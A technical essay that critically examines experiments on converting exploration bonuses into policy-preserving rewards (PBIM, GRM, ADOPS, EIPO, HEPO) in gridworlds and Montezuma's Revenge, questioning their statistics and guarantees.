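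There is also a small doubt about whether PBIM and GRM were compared on equal terms. The PBIM figures in the October paper match those in the May paper to the last digit, so Forbes and colleagues evidently reused the earlier results. The two papers give different descriptions of the average that normalisation subtracts, so the normalised PBIM and GRM agents may have subtracted different averages.

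### How many agents did they train?

Forbes and colleagues report that nearly all the DoorKey differences are statistically significant, often by a wide margin. The May paper gives a $t$ value of 36.5 for the gap between normalised PBIM and the plain bonus in the harshest setting. A $t$ value is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference, and values above about 2 usually count as significant.

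The published averages and standard deviations show how many observations must have gone into the test. The averages are 51.2 and 62.0, and the standard deviations are 22.7 and 27.9. With $n$ observations for each scheme,

$$n \approx (22.7^2 + 27.9^2)\left(\frac{36.5}{62.0 - 51.2}\right)^2 \approx 14{,}800$$

The test most likely reached 14,800 by counting every logged value from every process as an independent observation, since nobody trained that many agents. Each run used 16 parallel processes, and the final averages come from the last 1,000 log records, which makes 16,000 values, close to 14,800.

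The 16 processes are not independent, because parallel processes in PPO programs of this kind are normally copies of the environment that all train a single network. Forbes and Roberts call them "16 trials" in their short abstract on the same experiment, but not in either of the longer papers, and none of the three gives the number of separate DoorKey training runs. The descriptions are consistent with one run for each scheme and setting. Even if the 16 processes had been separate agents with the same spread of results, $t$ would be only 1.2.

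*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares a single trained agent to one rat, and the algorithm that produced it to the rat's subspecies. Thousands of measurements of one rat can show precisely how that rat behaves, but they provide little information about other rats. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, likewise count each training run's final performance as one observation. They estimate that an experimenter needs close to 20 runs per algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs, and more than 50 to detect one half that size.

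A single run is especially unreliable in DoorKey, because agents there either learn the task or fail almost completely. Final episode lengths cluster near 37 and near 635, with a few between 50 and 62. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that even a dozen runs may not be enough to estimate the average of such a split distribution. The share of runs that succeed would be more useful, but it can't be estimated from one run. The two failures without a bonus count as only one piece of evidence, because $\alpha$ has no effect there. Both cells describe the same experiment, and their figures match.

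Results from only a few runs can also mislead. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, compares results from 3 and 20 random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. With three seeds, the ranking of the methods was unclear. On two of the eight tasks, three runs happened to agree closely, but the next 17 contradicted them.

The DoorKey results still provide some evidence, because neighbouring settings act as rough repetitions. At $\gamma = 0.995$, the four runs with a delay of ten steps ended between 37.1 and 38.0, and the two with the plain bonus ended at 60.5 and 62.0. If the schemes were equivalent, all four would finish ahead of both others by chance about one time in fifteen. That is fair evidence for GRM with $D = 10$, but much weaker than a $t$ value of 36.5 suggests. For smaller differences, such as 37.3 against 36.4 in the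 mildest setting, a single run on each side is not enough to show which scheme is better. One of the published tests also wrongly gives $p = 0.32$ for a $t$ value of 1.8. With samples of this size, the one-sided $p$ would be about 0.036.

### The short cliff

In cliff walking, the agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid and has to reach the bottom-right corner. Every tile between them on the bottom row is a cliff. Falling off gives −100 and ends the episode, the goal gives 100, and any other step gives −1. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge, takes 13 steps and has a total reward of 88. Moves always succeed, and the agents used Q-learning with a table of values.

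The bonus came from RND, with the slow predictor and large scaling factor that kept it from fading. An agent doesn't need a bonus in an environment this small, so the experiment tests whether a conversion can neutralise one that only hinders the agent. The unit of evidence is sound here because Forbes and colleagues trained ten agents per scheme in both papers.

| | May 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
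| Reward schemes | 4 | 8 |
| Training episodes | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of random actions | falls from 100% by 0.04 points per episode | falls from 100% by 0.5 points per episode |
| Episode at which it reaches its 10% minimum | 2,250 | 180 |
| No bonus | learns the task | optimal route after about 500 episodes |
| Plain RND bonus | doesn't reach the goal | catches up after about 4,000 episodes |
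| PBIM, not normalised | doesn't reach the goal | slower than no bonus, much faster than RND |
| PBIM, normalised | same return as no bonus | learns about as fast as no bonus |

The change in the exploration schedule could account for much of the disagreement. The shortest route passes ten cliff tiles, and a random action beside any of them has a one in four chance of taking the agent off the cliff. At episode 500, agents in the May experiment still chose 80% of their actions at random, so even an agent that knew the best route would have survived the edge only about 11% of the time. In the October experiment, such an agent would have survived about 78% of the time at the same stage.

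The RND agents in May had only 1,750 episodes at the lowest level of randomness before training stopped, while those in October needed about 3,800 such episodes to catch up. RND never reached the goal in May, but it might have done so with more training. In October, RND made learning about eight times slower, which is a serious problem but did not ruin the final policy. Forbes and colleagues call it a textbook case of the noisy TV problem, although nothing in this environment is random.

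Normalised PBIM removed most of that damage in both papers, as did normalised GRM with either delay in the October paper. Without normalisation, the damage grew with the delay. It was slight for GRM with $D = 1$ and greater for GRM with $D = 10$ and for PBIM. The ranking was less clear in the final tests, which had no random actions. Only agents trained with no bonus or with GRM at $D = 1$, normalised or not, consistently took the 13-step route. A map of the most common action in each cell shows the optimal route for normalised PBIM and normalised GRM with $D = 10$, but it hides individual agents' mistakes.

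Some agents with a converted bonus still took a longer route, but this does not contradict the theorem. Their tables don't record how much bonus is still to be subtracted, so they can get stuck like the agent with the two doors.

### The long cliff

The longer version was meant to show that a conversion can also help. The grid is 4 by 50, which puts the goal much too far away to reach by random wandering, so Forbes and colleagues expected a bonus to be necessary. In May they compared no bonus, plain RND and normalised PBIM over 10,000 episodes. Only normalised PBIM earned significantly more than no bonus, and none of the three learned a stable policy. Average returns stayed below −100, so the agents were mostly still falling off, and the RND agents never got past the 42nd column. The PBIM agents had found the goal, but what they had learned about it had not yet spread back along the route.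 Forbes and colleagues called the experiment preliminary.

In October, PBIM no longer had an advantage. The agent trained without a bonus earned the second-highest reward during training, behind GRM with $D = 1$, and was among the best in the final tests, with an average return of about 48. Both versions of GRM with $D = 1$, normalised GRM with $D = 10$ and normalised PBIM did equally well in those tests. The remaining schemes, including plain RND, needed at most one more step on average.

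On the long cliff, the agent without a bonus fell off the cliff in the earlier paper but walked almost the best possible route in the later one. This time the exploration schedule can't be the reason, because the published settings are the same in both papers: 10,000 episodes, a limit of 100 steps, a discount factor of 0.99, the decline in random actions, the RND settings and ten runs per scheme. Something else must have changed, but Forbes and colleagues don't comment on the reversal.

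Neither paper gives the Q-table's learning rate or starting values, and the starting values could matter a great deal. If every entry starts at zero, each ordinary step gives a reward of -1 and lowers the value of the action just taken below the values of untried actions. The agent then explores systematically without any bonus, for the same reason that optimistic initial values help, and the long cliff would hardly test exploration bonuses.

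Rewards during training are a poor guide to the quality of the final policy. Even when only 10% of actions are random, an agent that follows the shortest route past 48 cliff tiles falls off in about 70% of episodes. A more cautious agent that walks one row higher takes two more steps and usually survives, so it scores higher in training but lower in the final test. Forbes and colleagues point out this effect for the short cliff. GRM's lead during training with $D = 1$ is therefore not evidence of a better final policy.

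Ten runs per scheme are also too few to distinguish agents whose routes differ by a step or less. By Colas and colleagues' figures, reliably detecting a difference of two standard deviations takes slightly more than ten runs. The October paper reports no significance tests for either cliff environment.

Bahrpeyma cites sparse gridworld tasks as validation of the conditions behind PBIM and GRM. A proof establishes those conditions, and an experiment can only show whether a particular learner benefits from them. The October results on the cliffs support the claim that a normalised conversion can make a distracting bonus nearly harmless, but they don't show that any conversion explores better than an agent with no bonus. The DoorKey results offer some evidence of that, since several conversions solved the task at a discount factor where the agent without a bonus failed, though this may come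 from a single run. Forbes and colleagues concluded in their 2025 paper that GRM is effectively unsuitable for complex environments that require a lot of exploration over long episodes.

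## What happens in a long game with very sparse rewards?

A good agent finishes DoorKey or cliff walking within a few dozen steps. An episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* can last thousands of steps, and a good player tries to stay alive as long as possible. When Forbes and colleagues tested their conversions on this game in 2025, PBIM never scored a point. GRM scored some points, but fewer than the plain RND bonus.

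### The game and the experiment

The player explores a pyramid full of traps, collecting keys and treasure. Burda and colleagues note that even under optimal play, the rewards are hundreds of steps apart, with deadly obstacles in between. An agent that acts at random picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Still, several algorithms with no special exploration method reach about 2,500 points, roughly half the average human score of 4,753. Scoring much higher has usually required an exploration bonus, human demonstrations or access to the emulator's memory.

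Bonus-chasing is also a problem in this game. Forbes and colleagues started from *PPO RND*, a public implementation of the RND agent. The implementation's notes list "dancing with skulls" among the obstacles that seriously affect performance.

The agents trained with PPO on 32 copies of the game at once, for 30,000 rounds of updates. Burda and colleagues used 128 copies in most of their experiments and found that more copies gave higher scores, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. An episode could last up to 4,500 steps, or 18,000 frames, with one decision every four frames. The discount factor for the bonus was 0.99.

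The two groups also treated the task reward differently. Burda and colleagues clipped each reward to at most 1, so a key worth 100 points counted as much as a jewel worth 1,000. Clipping can change which policy is best, and that would be awkward in a study of policy invariance. Forbes and colleagues instead divided the rewards by 1,000, which made the first key worth 0.1.

Forbes and colleagues trained 20 agents with plain RND, 10 with each version of GRM (normalised and non-normalised), and only one with each version of PBIM.

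### A balance that doubles every 69 steps

Under PBIM, the policy almost immediately put nearly all its probability on one action, and the agent stood still. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to the size of the final deduction. PBIM divides the outstanding balance by the discount factor at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the balance doubles about every 69 steps, or 65 times in a 4,500-step episode, even if the agent earns no further bonus. The table shows how large the deduction for the first bonus becomes, as a multiple of that bonus.

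| Length of episode | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.995$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 steps, a good DoorKey episode | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 640 steps, the DoorKey limit | 615 | 25 | 1.9 |
| 4,500 steps, the limit in *Montezuma's Revenge* | $4\times10^{19}$ | $6\times10^{9}$ | 90 |

After discounting, each deduction still exactly cancels its bonus, as the theorem requires, but a neural network has to learn from the full, undiscounted deduction.

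The agent doesn't have to survive until the time limit to run into trouble. With a steady bonus of $b$ per step, the balance after $t$ steps is

$$B_t = b\,\frac{\gamma^{-t}-1}{1-\gamma}$$

For a bonus of 0.01 and an episode of 1,000 steps, that comes to about 23,000, compared with 0.1 for the key in the first room.

Normalisation can't reliably prevent this, although subtracting the average bonus lets surpluses and shortfalls offset each other. To keep the balance from growing, a step's bonus must fall short of the average by at least $(1-\gamma)B_t$, and because the bonus is never negative, the shortfall can't exceed the average $\bar F$. Once the balance passes $\bar F/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 average bonuses when $\gamma=0.99$, it grows at every step even if the agent finds nothing new. A negative balance can also keep growing in magnitude, and the agent then ends the episode with a very large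 reward instead of a penalty.

The huge deductions probably make the agent stand still through their effect on the policy update. PPO programs usually keep the policy somewhat random by adding a small reward for unpredictability, which Burda and colleagues weighted at 0.001. That reward has no effect against credits in the thousands or millions, so a few updates can drive the probability of one action close to 1. The agent then no longer tries the other actions and can't correct the mistake. Standing still also makes the problem worse, because the starting ledge is safe and an agent that stays there survives until the time limit, where the deduction is largest.

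This problem wasn't visible in DoorKey because success there ends the episode, so as an agent improves, its episodes get shorter and the deductions shrink. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a better agent usually lives longer, so its deductions grow as it learns.

A discount factor of 0.999 for the bonus would reduce the worst factor to 90, well below the 615 possible with PBIM in DoorKey. The evidence on whether RND still works well with that change is mixed. Burda and colleagues found that agents trained on the bonus alone explored more rooms at 0.999 than at 0.99, and one reached 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. When they trained agents on the task reward as well, the higher value lowered the score.

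### Why did the shortest delay do best?

GRM keeps its deductions from exploding if it makes them soon enough. Forbes and colleagues trained one agent at each of a wide range of delays and found that shorter delays were consistently better, with $D = 1$ the best. They take this as further evidence that long delays make the deductions explode.

That explanation works for delays of many hundreds of steps, but not for short ones. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a deduction ten steps later is only 11% larger than the bonus. A one-step delay also leaves an action with only about 5% of the credit for its bonus when $\lambda = 0.95$, as in Burda and colleagues' settings. If the agents had mainly lacked guidance, somewhat longer delays should have helped.

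Blame may be a better explanation. The deduction counts against every action between the bonus and the deduction, and this blame adds noise to the learning signal. Here is the total for a single bonus of size $F$ and an untrained critic, again with $\lambda = 0.95$:

| Delay | Size of the deduction | Total blame on later actions |
|---|---|---|
| $D = 1$ | $1.01F$ | $1.0F$ |
| $D = 10$ | $1.11F$ | $8.5F$ |
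| $D = 100$ | $2.73F$ | $46F$ |
| $D = 1{,}000$ | $23{,}000F$ | $390{,}000F$ |

A shorter delay therefore interferes less with what the agent learns from the task reward. By the same reasoning, a delay of zero, which is no bonus at all, would interfere least. A search in which shorter delays always do better thus suggests that the converted bonus may have helped little at any delay. The main comparison doesn't include an agent trained without a bonus, so it shows that GRM did worse than RND, but not whether GRM did better than no bonus.

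### How far behind was GRM?

Both versions with $D = 1$ ended with a lower average task reward than plain RND ($p = 0.009$ for the normalised version and $p = 0.031$ for the unnormalised one). If these $p$ values come from ordinary two-sided $t$ tests comparing groups of 20 and 10 agents, the gaps are about 1.1 and 0.9 times the standard deviation between agents. These gaps are large, but the scores of individual RND and GRM agents would still overlap.

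The samples here are separately trained agents, which makes them much better evidence than the samples in DoorKey. A $t$ test on ten agents is still somewhat unreliable in this game. Burda and colleagues ran the same setting with five random seeds and then with ten, and got very different averages, though they had also changed their code in between. They explain that a score can depend on a single choice, such as going left or right out of the first room, which produces many outliers. This is a bigger problem for the search over delays, where each delay had only one run.

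Unnormalised GRM did slightly better than normalised GRM, whereas the normalised version did better in DoorKey for $D = 1$ at $\gamma = 0.995$. Forbes and colleagues suggest that normalisation fixes a bias towards long episodes, and that this bias does no harm in a game where surviving longer tends to bring a higher score. However, the difference between the two versions may be due to chance ($p = 0.37$).

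My main reservation would be the kind any engineer raises about a baseline, namely tuning.

The published search covers the delay but not the bonus weight. Plain RND used its original weight of 1, and other runs in the same study suggest that a lower weight works better. GRM with $D = 1$ might need a higher weight because so little of each bonus remains as credit, but a higher weight would also increase the blame.

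### What happens at game over

Forbes and colleagues attribute the failures to long delays, but the conversions also undo a deliberate feature of the RND agent. Burda and colleagues let the bonus return continue past "game over" into the next game, but end the task return at game over. They imagine a player who attempts a risky manoeuvre to reach a secret room. If her bonus return ended at game over, failing would mean losing all the novelty she might still have found, and she would become too cautious. In reality, she loses only the time it takes to play her way back. The task return has to end at game over because an agent could otherwise collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

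After a PBIM or GRM conversion, the bonuses in each later episode sum to zero, so extending the return past game over adds nothing to it. The conversion therefore removes the long-run value of novelty the agent might find in its next game. Until the critic has learned about the final deduction, PBIM also discourages the agent from ending an episode, which encourages the caution that Burda and colleagues wanted to avoid. This effect is small for GRM with $D = 1$, because at most one bonus remains to be deducted.

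They compared agents whose bonus return continued past game over with agents whose bonus return stopped there. With no task reward, the agents whose return continued found more rooms and scored higher. With the task reward included, they still found more rooms, but the average scores were about the same. Stopping at game over is therefore unlikely to explain much of GRM's lower score. The comparison is only a rough guide, though, because an ordinary bonus that stops at game over still rewards novelty within the episode.

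### What one game can show

PBIM's failure should carry over to other environments, even though the evidence is one run per version. The compound growth of the deductions does not depend on the game, so any task with episodes of thousands of steps and a discount factor of 0.99 will produce deductions of this size. The GRM result is narrower because it covers one bonus, one learning algorithm and one delay, in a game that is in some ways the least favourable choice for a conversion.

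In Taïga and colleagues' comparison of sixty Atari games, *Montezuma's Revenge* was the game where bonuses helped enormously, so a method that weakens the bonus could greatly reduce the score there. Such a method could help more in a game like *Chopper Command*, where agents scored much lower with RND than without it, but Forbes and colleagues didn't test a game like that.

Protecting the optimal policy also matters less when no agent comes near it. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the player must open two locked doors at the end, which means leaving two easier doors shut and giving up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues report that their agent rarely found this strategy because the bonus for saving keys was too small. Converting the bonus to potential-based form can't supply that incentive. The score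 in this game depends mostly on how well a bonus guides exploration, which policy invariance does not guarantee.

The experiment suggests that dancing with skulls wasn't RND's main limitation. With $D = 1$, a steady bonus for jumping over a skull becomes a slight penalty, so an agent limited mainly by that habit should have gained from the conversion. Either the habit does little harm, or GRM lost more in guidance than it gained by discouraging the habit. In the same experiment, PIES also finished below RND, while the ADOPS variants finished above it.

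### Later tests

As of December 2026, there appear to be no later tests of PBIM or GRM in another large environment, and none in robotics or language-model training. The robot-arm experiments of Liang and colleagues come closest, but their bonus was already a difference of potentials, so it needed no conversion. The curiosity bonus for language models described earlier was used in training without conversion.

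Researchers who use novelty bonuses have mostly continued to add them directly. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies two bonuses, NovelD and E3B, where E3B rewards observations that look unusual compared with earlier ones in the same episode. The paper acknowledges that neither bonus is potential-based and that either may change the optimal policy. It tests for that effect with a variant of the reward instead of converting the bonuses.

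*DynCur-Geo* (2026) trains an agent to find a target location using a potential-based reward for getting closer and a separate curiosity bonus that shrinks near the target. Only the potential-based reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Shrinking the bonus should reduce the agent's incentive to wait near the target, but the bonus keeps a minimum weight, so some incentive may remain.

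The most relevant new evidence again comes from small gridworlds. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) trained agents with a limited view on two 9-by-9 navigation tasks, with ten runs per condition. The potentials measured distance to the goal, not novelty. Shaping rewards with the same discounted objective produced very different training results. A potential based on the shortest path helped in a task with lava, where the agent otherwise couldn't find the opening. It didn't help in an easier task because agents already solved that one almost every time.

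Grześ introduced the rule of setting the final potential to zero to protect the optimal policy, but the rule increased deaths early in training. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, for example, the agent gets a positive reward for dying because the potential is reset to zero.

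## Can optimal policies be protected without a potential?

PBIM and GRM protect optimal policies by making every bonus cancel out. Researchers have also tried removing the bonus before training ends, reducing it only where it would change the agent's preferences, adjusting its weight to satisfy a constraint, and using it only to train a separate policy that gathers data.

Some tasks need no protection. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* proves this for a simplified task in which the agent must reproduce a dictated sequence of $k$ tokens. If the bonus is never negative and depends only on past observations, getting more tokens right can only add to the agent's total bonus, so the bonus can't favour a mistake. With sparse task rewards, the proof also requires a discount factor above $(k-1)/k$, which is 0.95 for 20 tokens. Few exploration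 problems are like this, because an agent can usually find novelty in places unrelated to the task.

### Fading the bonus to zero

Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) after they found the error in the 2015 conversion. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone. A second value function $\Phi$ learns from the negative of the advice, as in the faulty method, but it affects only the choice of action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

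$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent learns without advice, so any convergence guarantees for its algorithm apply again.

In the four-cell grid, PIES still found the shortest route when the advice pointed away from the goal. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice in a 20-by-20 grid and in cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose $C$ to suit the advice. In the four-cell grid, they used 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice, but a designer can't make that choice without knowing whether the advice is good.

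Forbes and colleagues adapted PIES for *Montezuma's Revenge* by lowering the weight of the RND bonus by 1/15,000 after each round of updates, so that it reached zero halfway through training. The 20 agents did well early on, but their scores dropped quickly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. They finished below plain RND, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.059$). Forbes and colleagues conclude that PIES can either protect the optimal policy or make good use of the bonus, but struggles to do both.

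It's unclear why the scores fell instead of levelling off, since the task rewards remained after the bonus was removed and the agent had already learned to get them. Those rewards may have been too rare and too small to stop PPO's entropy bonus from making the policy more random. The main comparison also tested only one rate of fading out the exploration bonus.

Fading did better in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022), which tested a version of RND whose weight declines to a preset minimum. On the Atari games where RND beats training on the task reward alone, this version had almost the same average score as plain RND. But a minimum above zero would leave some of the conflict with the task in place. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends a bonus that fades by itself. This avoids a fixed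 schedule, but the designer then can't say in advance when the protection will begin.

### Trimming the bonus with ADOPS

PIES removes harmless bonuses along with harmful ones. In 2025, Forbes and colleagues introduced action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which changes a bonus only where it would reverse how an action ranks against the agent's current policy under the task's reward.

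ADOPS needs separate critics for the task reward and the bonus. Let $V_E$ be the expected future task reward under the current policy, $V_I$ the expected future bonus, and $Q_E$ the expected task return after the action in question. The break-even bonus, at which the action looks exactly as good as the current policy, is

$$c = V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Forbes and colleagues write their rule as an amount to add to the bonus $F$, which is the same as replacing $F$ with

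$$F' = \begin{cases}\min(F,\; c-\varepsilon) & \text{if } Q_E < V_E\\ \max(F,\; c) & \text{if } Q_E \ge V_E\end{cases}$$

If an action is worse for the task than the current policy, its bonus is capped just below break-even. Otherwise, its bonus is at least break-even. The constant $\varepsilon$ was $10^{-7}$ in the experiments.

Suppose that $V_E = 1.0$ and $Q_E = 0.8$, so the action is worse for the task. The bonus is 1, $V_I$ is 0.5 in both states and $\gamma = 0.99$. With the full bonus, the action has a total value of $0.8 + 1 + 0.495 = 2.295$, against 1.5 for the current policy, so the agent would prefer it. The break-even bonus is

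$$c = 1.0 - 0.8 + 0.5 - 0.495 = 0.205$$

ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.205, which puts the action's value $10^{-7}$ below the current policy's. If the original bonus had been 0.1, ADOPS would not have changed it.

The floor helps when the task leads the agent away from novelty. Suppose an action is good for the task, with a $Q_E$ of 1.1, but its bonus is 0 and $V_I$ in the next state is only 0.1. Its total value is 1.199, which is below 1.5, so ADOPS raises the bonus to 0.301 to bring the total up to 1.5.

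In the first example, PBIM would eventually deduct the whole bonus from the novel action. ADOPS lets the agent keep about a fifth of the bonus, and would let the agent keep all of it if the action were also good for the task. ADOPS also does not require episodes to end or the bonus to be future-agnostic.

### Rewards that no conversion can produce

Forbes and colleagues prove that some safe rewards fail the boundary condition by using a bonus equal to the task reward, $F_t = R_t$. This bonus doubles every policy's return, so the best policy stays the best. But it adds more to the expected return of better actions, which no GRM reward can do.

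In the five-cell maze, the bonus adds 0.81 to the return from the direct route and 0.66 to the return from the route through the dead end. PBIM would remove the bonus, because it comes only on the last step, where PBIM gives none. ADOPS with accurate critics leaves it unchanged, because it already favors the same actions as the task reward.

The example has little practical use, because doubling the reward gives an agent no new information about where to explore. A designer wants something closer to a small bonus for entering the dead end, not large enough to make the detour worthwhile. GRM would cancel this bonus, while the ideal form of ADOPS, which uses the optimal values, could let the agent keep it.

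### How strong is the ADOPS guarantee?

Forbes and colleagues prove that ADOPS preserves the set of optimal policies if training ends only in what they call *stable* policies. A policy is unstable if the agent could change its action in one state without losing anything, and the old action would then be strictly worse. They argue that any competent algorithm would leave such a policy, because exploring small changes would reveal the better action.

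ADOPS needs this assumption because its corrections stop once actions are tied. Suppose the agent currently takes a novel action that is worse for the task. The better action has little novelty, so ADOPS raises that action's bonus only until the two are tied, and the agent gains nothing by switching. If the agent does switch, the old action's value falls below the new one's by just $10^{-7}$. The first key in *Montezuma's Revenge* was worth 0.1 in these experiments, a million times as much, and a neural network's errors can easily be larger than $10^{-7}$. An agent could therefore keep taking the worse action for a long time without contradicting the theorem, which is about exact values.

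The proof also uses the true values of $V_E$, $Q_E$ and $V_I$, while the program has only estimates. Forbes and colleagues argue that bounded errors in the critics lead to bounded errors in the values the agent learns. But near the boundary between the two cases, a tiny error can change the bonus a lot. For example, an action might be exactly as good for the task as the current policy, with a bonus of 1 and $V_I = 0.5$ in both states. If the critics underestimate the action by 0.001, ADOPS cuts its bonus to 0.006, but if they overestimate it by 0.001, the agent keeps the full bonus. Before the agent has found much task reward, such errors largely determine which bonuses it keeps.

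Random outcomes can also make a worse action look better if the program estimates $Q_E$ from a single step, as a PPO program with only a state-value critic would have to. Suppose an action turns out 1 better than the current policy 40% of the time and 1 worse 60% of the time, an average of −0.2, and the bonus adds 2 to its apparent advantage each time. ADOPS leaves the good outcomes at 3 and cuts the bad ones to just below 0, so the action looks better than the current policy by about 1.2 on average. The theorem avoids this problem only because its $Q_E$ is an average over outcomes.

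The floor can sustain a bonus after the novelty has worn off. If the bonus for a final step has fallen from 1 to 0.2 but the critic still predicts 1, an action with $Q_E = V_E$ receives a corrected bonus of 1. Training the critic on these corrected bonuses provides no signal that its prediction is too high.

### Phasing the correction in

Because the critics are least reliable at the start, Forbes and colleagues also tested ADOPES, which phases in the correction. It pays

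$$F + \zeta\,(F' - F)$$

where $\zeta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The agent starts with the ordinary bonus and ends with the ADOPS version.

ADOPES provides the full guarantee only when $\zeta$ reaches 1, so the guarantee is missing for most of training. In the worked example, $\zeta = 0.5$ gives a bonus of about 0.60 and a total value of about 1.90, so the agent still prefers the worse action. The full correction lowers that action's value to just below break-even, so any noticeably smaller correction leaves it above break-even.

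In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues trained 20 agents with ADOPS, 20 with ADOPES and 20 with a version of ADOPES that started from half the usual bonus. All three groups had higher average task rewards than plain RND, GRM and PBIM.

| Comparison | $p$ |
|---|---|
| ADOPES above RND | 0.038 |
| ADOPS above PIES | 0.000044 |
| ADOPES above PIES | 0.0000024 |
| ADOPES with half the bonus above PIES | 0.000064 |

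Plain ADOPS had a higher average than RND, but the paper reports no $p$ value for that comparison and calls only ADOPES's advantage significant. So the experiment doesn't establish that plain ADOPS beats an uncorrected bonus.

The result for ADOPES is also less secure than the comparisons with PIES. A $p$ value of 0.038 with 20 agents in each group corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. This $p$ value would miss the usual significance threshold after a standard correction for comparing three variants with RND.

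ADOPS and ADOPES may also have gained partly by reducing the bonus. PIES did well while its bonus was shrinking, and ADOPES with half the bonus learned faster than the other versions, which suggests that RND's usual weight of 1 was too high. The comparison doesn't include an RND agent with half the bonus and no correction, which would have helped to separate the effect of a smaller bonus from that of the correction. The weight may not explain everything, since ADOPES at the usual weight had the best results overall.

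Two methods for training language models set similar limits. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a term for the model's uncertainty about its next token to the *advantage* $A$, an estimate of how much better a choice is than the model's usual behaviour. It caps that term at $|A|/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 2$, an advantage of −0.2 can rise no higher than −0.1, so the task keeps half of its influence. ADOPS can reduce that influence to almost nothing. *CDE* (2025) caps a curiosity bonus at a fraction of the original reward so that a negative reward stays negative. But limits on individual outcomes don't protect the average. With $\kappa = 2$, the action that is 1 better 40% of the time and 1 worse otherwise could go from an average of −0.2 to +0.3.

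### Tuning the bonus against the task

ADOPS judges one action at a time. Extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead puts a constraint on the whole policy. It looks for the policy with the highest combined return among those that earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. In training, this becomes a weighted reward

$$(1+\alpha)\,R_t + F_t$$

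with a multiplier $\alpha$ that the program adjusts as it goes. In the first episode of the five-cell maze, the detour through the dead end gains 1.15 in bonus and loses 0.15 in task return. The direct route has the higher weighted return once $\alpha$ exceeds about 6.5.

The best possible task return is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses that policy's return instead. When the policy trained with the bonus earns more task reward than the second policy, $\alpha$ falls and the bonus gets more weight; when it earns less, $\alpha$ rises. The two policies take turns gathering data, and each also learns from the other's data.

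If the task-only policy is optimal, any policy that satisfies the constraint is optimal too. But in a hard game, the task-only policy may earn nothing for a long time, and then even an agent that only chases bonuses meets the constraint. Sharing data reduces this problem, because the task-only policy can learn from rewards found by the policy trained with bonuses. Still, EIPO's guarantee depends on what the task-only policy learns.

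EIPO has been tested much more broadly than ADOPS. Chen and colleagues tested it with the RND bonus on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated the chance that a run with a given method beats a run with the task reward alone, averaged over the games. This was 0.65 for EIPO (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67) and 0.49 for plain RND, so the plain bonus hurt about as often as it helped.

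EIPO also kept the benefit of the bonus in games where it helped. The next table covers the games where RND beat training on the task reward alone, with scores relative to that training.

| Method | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 385 | 86 to 757 |
| RND with normalised task reward | 427 | 87 to 852 |
| RND with a fading bonus | 384 | 84 to 753 |
| EIPO | 436 | 109 to 875 |

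The intervals are too wide to rank the methods, but the table suggests that EIPO did well on easy games without losing performance on hard ones.

During training, $\alpha$ usually rose, which reduced the influence of the bonus, but in *Carnival* it fell near the end while the score jumped. A fixed fading schedule would have withdrawn the bonus just when it seems to have been useful. Across all games, EIPO had an estimated 0.59 chance of beating the fading version. Its gains were less consistent with ICM in place of RND, perhaps because its settings suited RND. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* also adjusts the weight automatically, on the grounds that the best balance can vary between tasks, stages of training and states.

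### Aiming for improvement instead of invariance

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, question whether policy invariance is the right goal. Their method, HEPO, adapts EIPO to heuristic rewards, which are hand-written to guide the agent, for example by rewarding it for moving a robot's hand towards a door handle. HEPO requires the agent to earn at least as much task reward as a policy trained on the heuristic alone. If the heuristic is good, this standard is demanding even when the agent learns very little from the task reward by itself.

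Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. HEPO had an estimated 62% chance of beating the heuristic-only policy. EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone but didn't beat the heuristic-only policy. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone.

They conclude that the guarantee of policy invariance rarely holds in practice, but the experiment doesn't show this. An agent can learn badly even if the optimal policy hasn't changed. Moreover, the baseline may not have been policy-invariant in the first place. It added

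$$\gamma\,h(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - h(s_t,a_t)$$

where $h$ is the heuristic reward, and at least some of these heuristics include a penalty on the agent's actions. This potential depends on the action that the agent is choosing, which is also the flaw in TEB's potential. Paying each of these rewards one step later, divided by $\gamma$, and handling the first and last steps correctly would give GRM with a delay of one step, which does preserve the optimal policies.

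HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the optimal policy, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Its constraint is also less helpful for an exploration bonus than for a good heuristic, because a policy trained only on novelty may earn very little task reward. An agent could then outperform that policy while still chasing bonuses.

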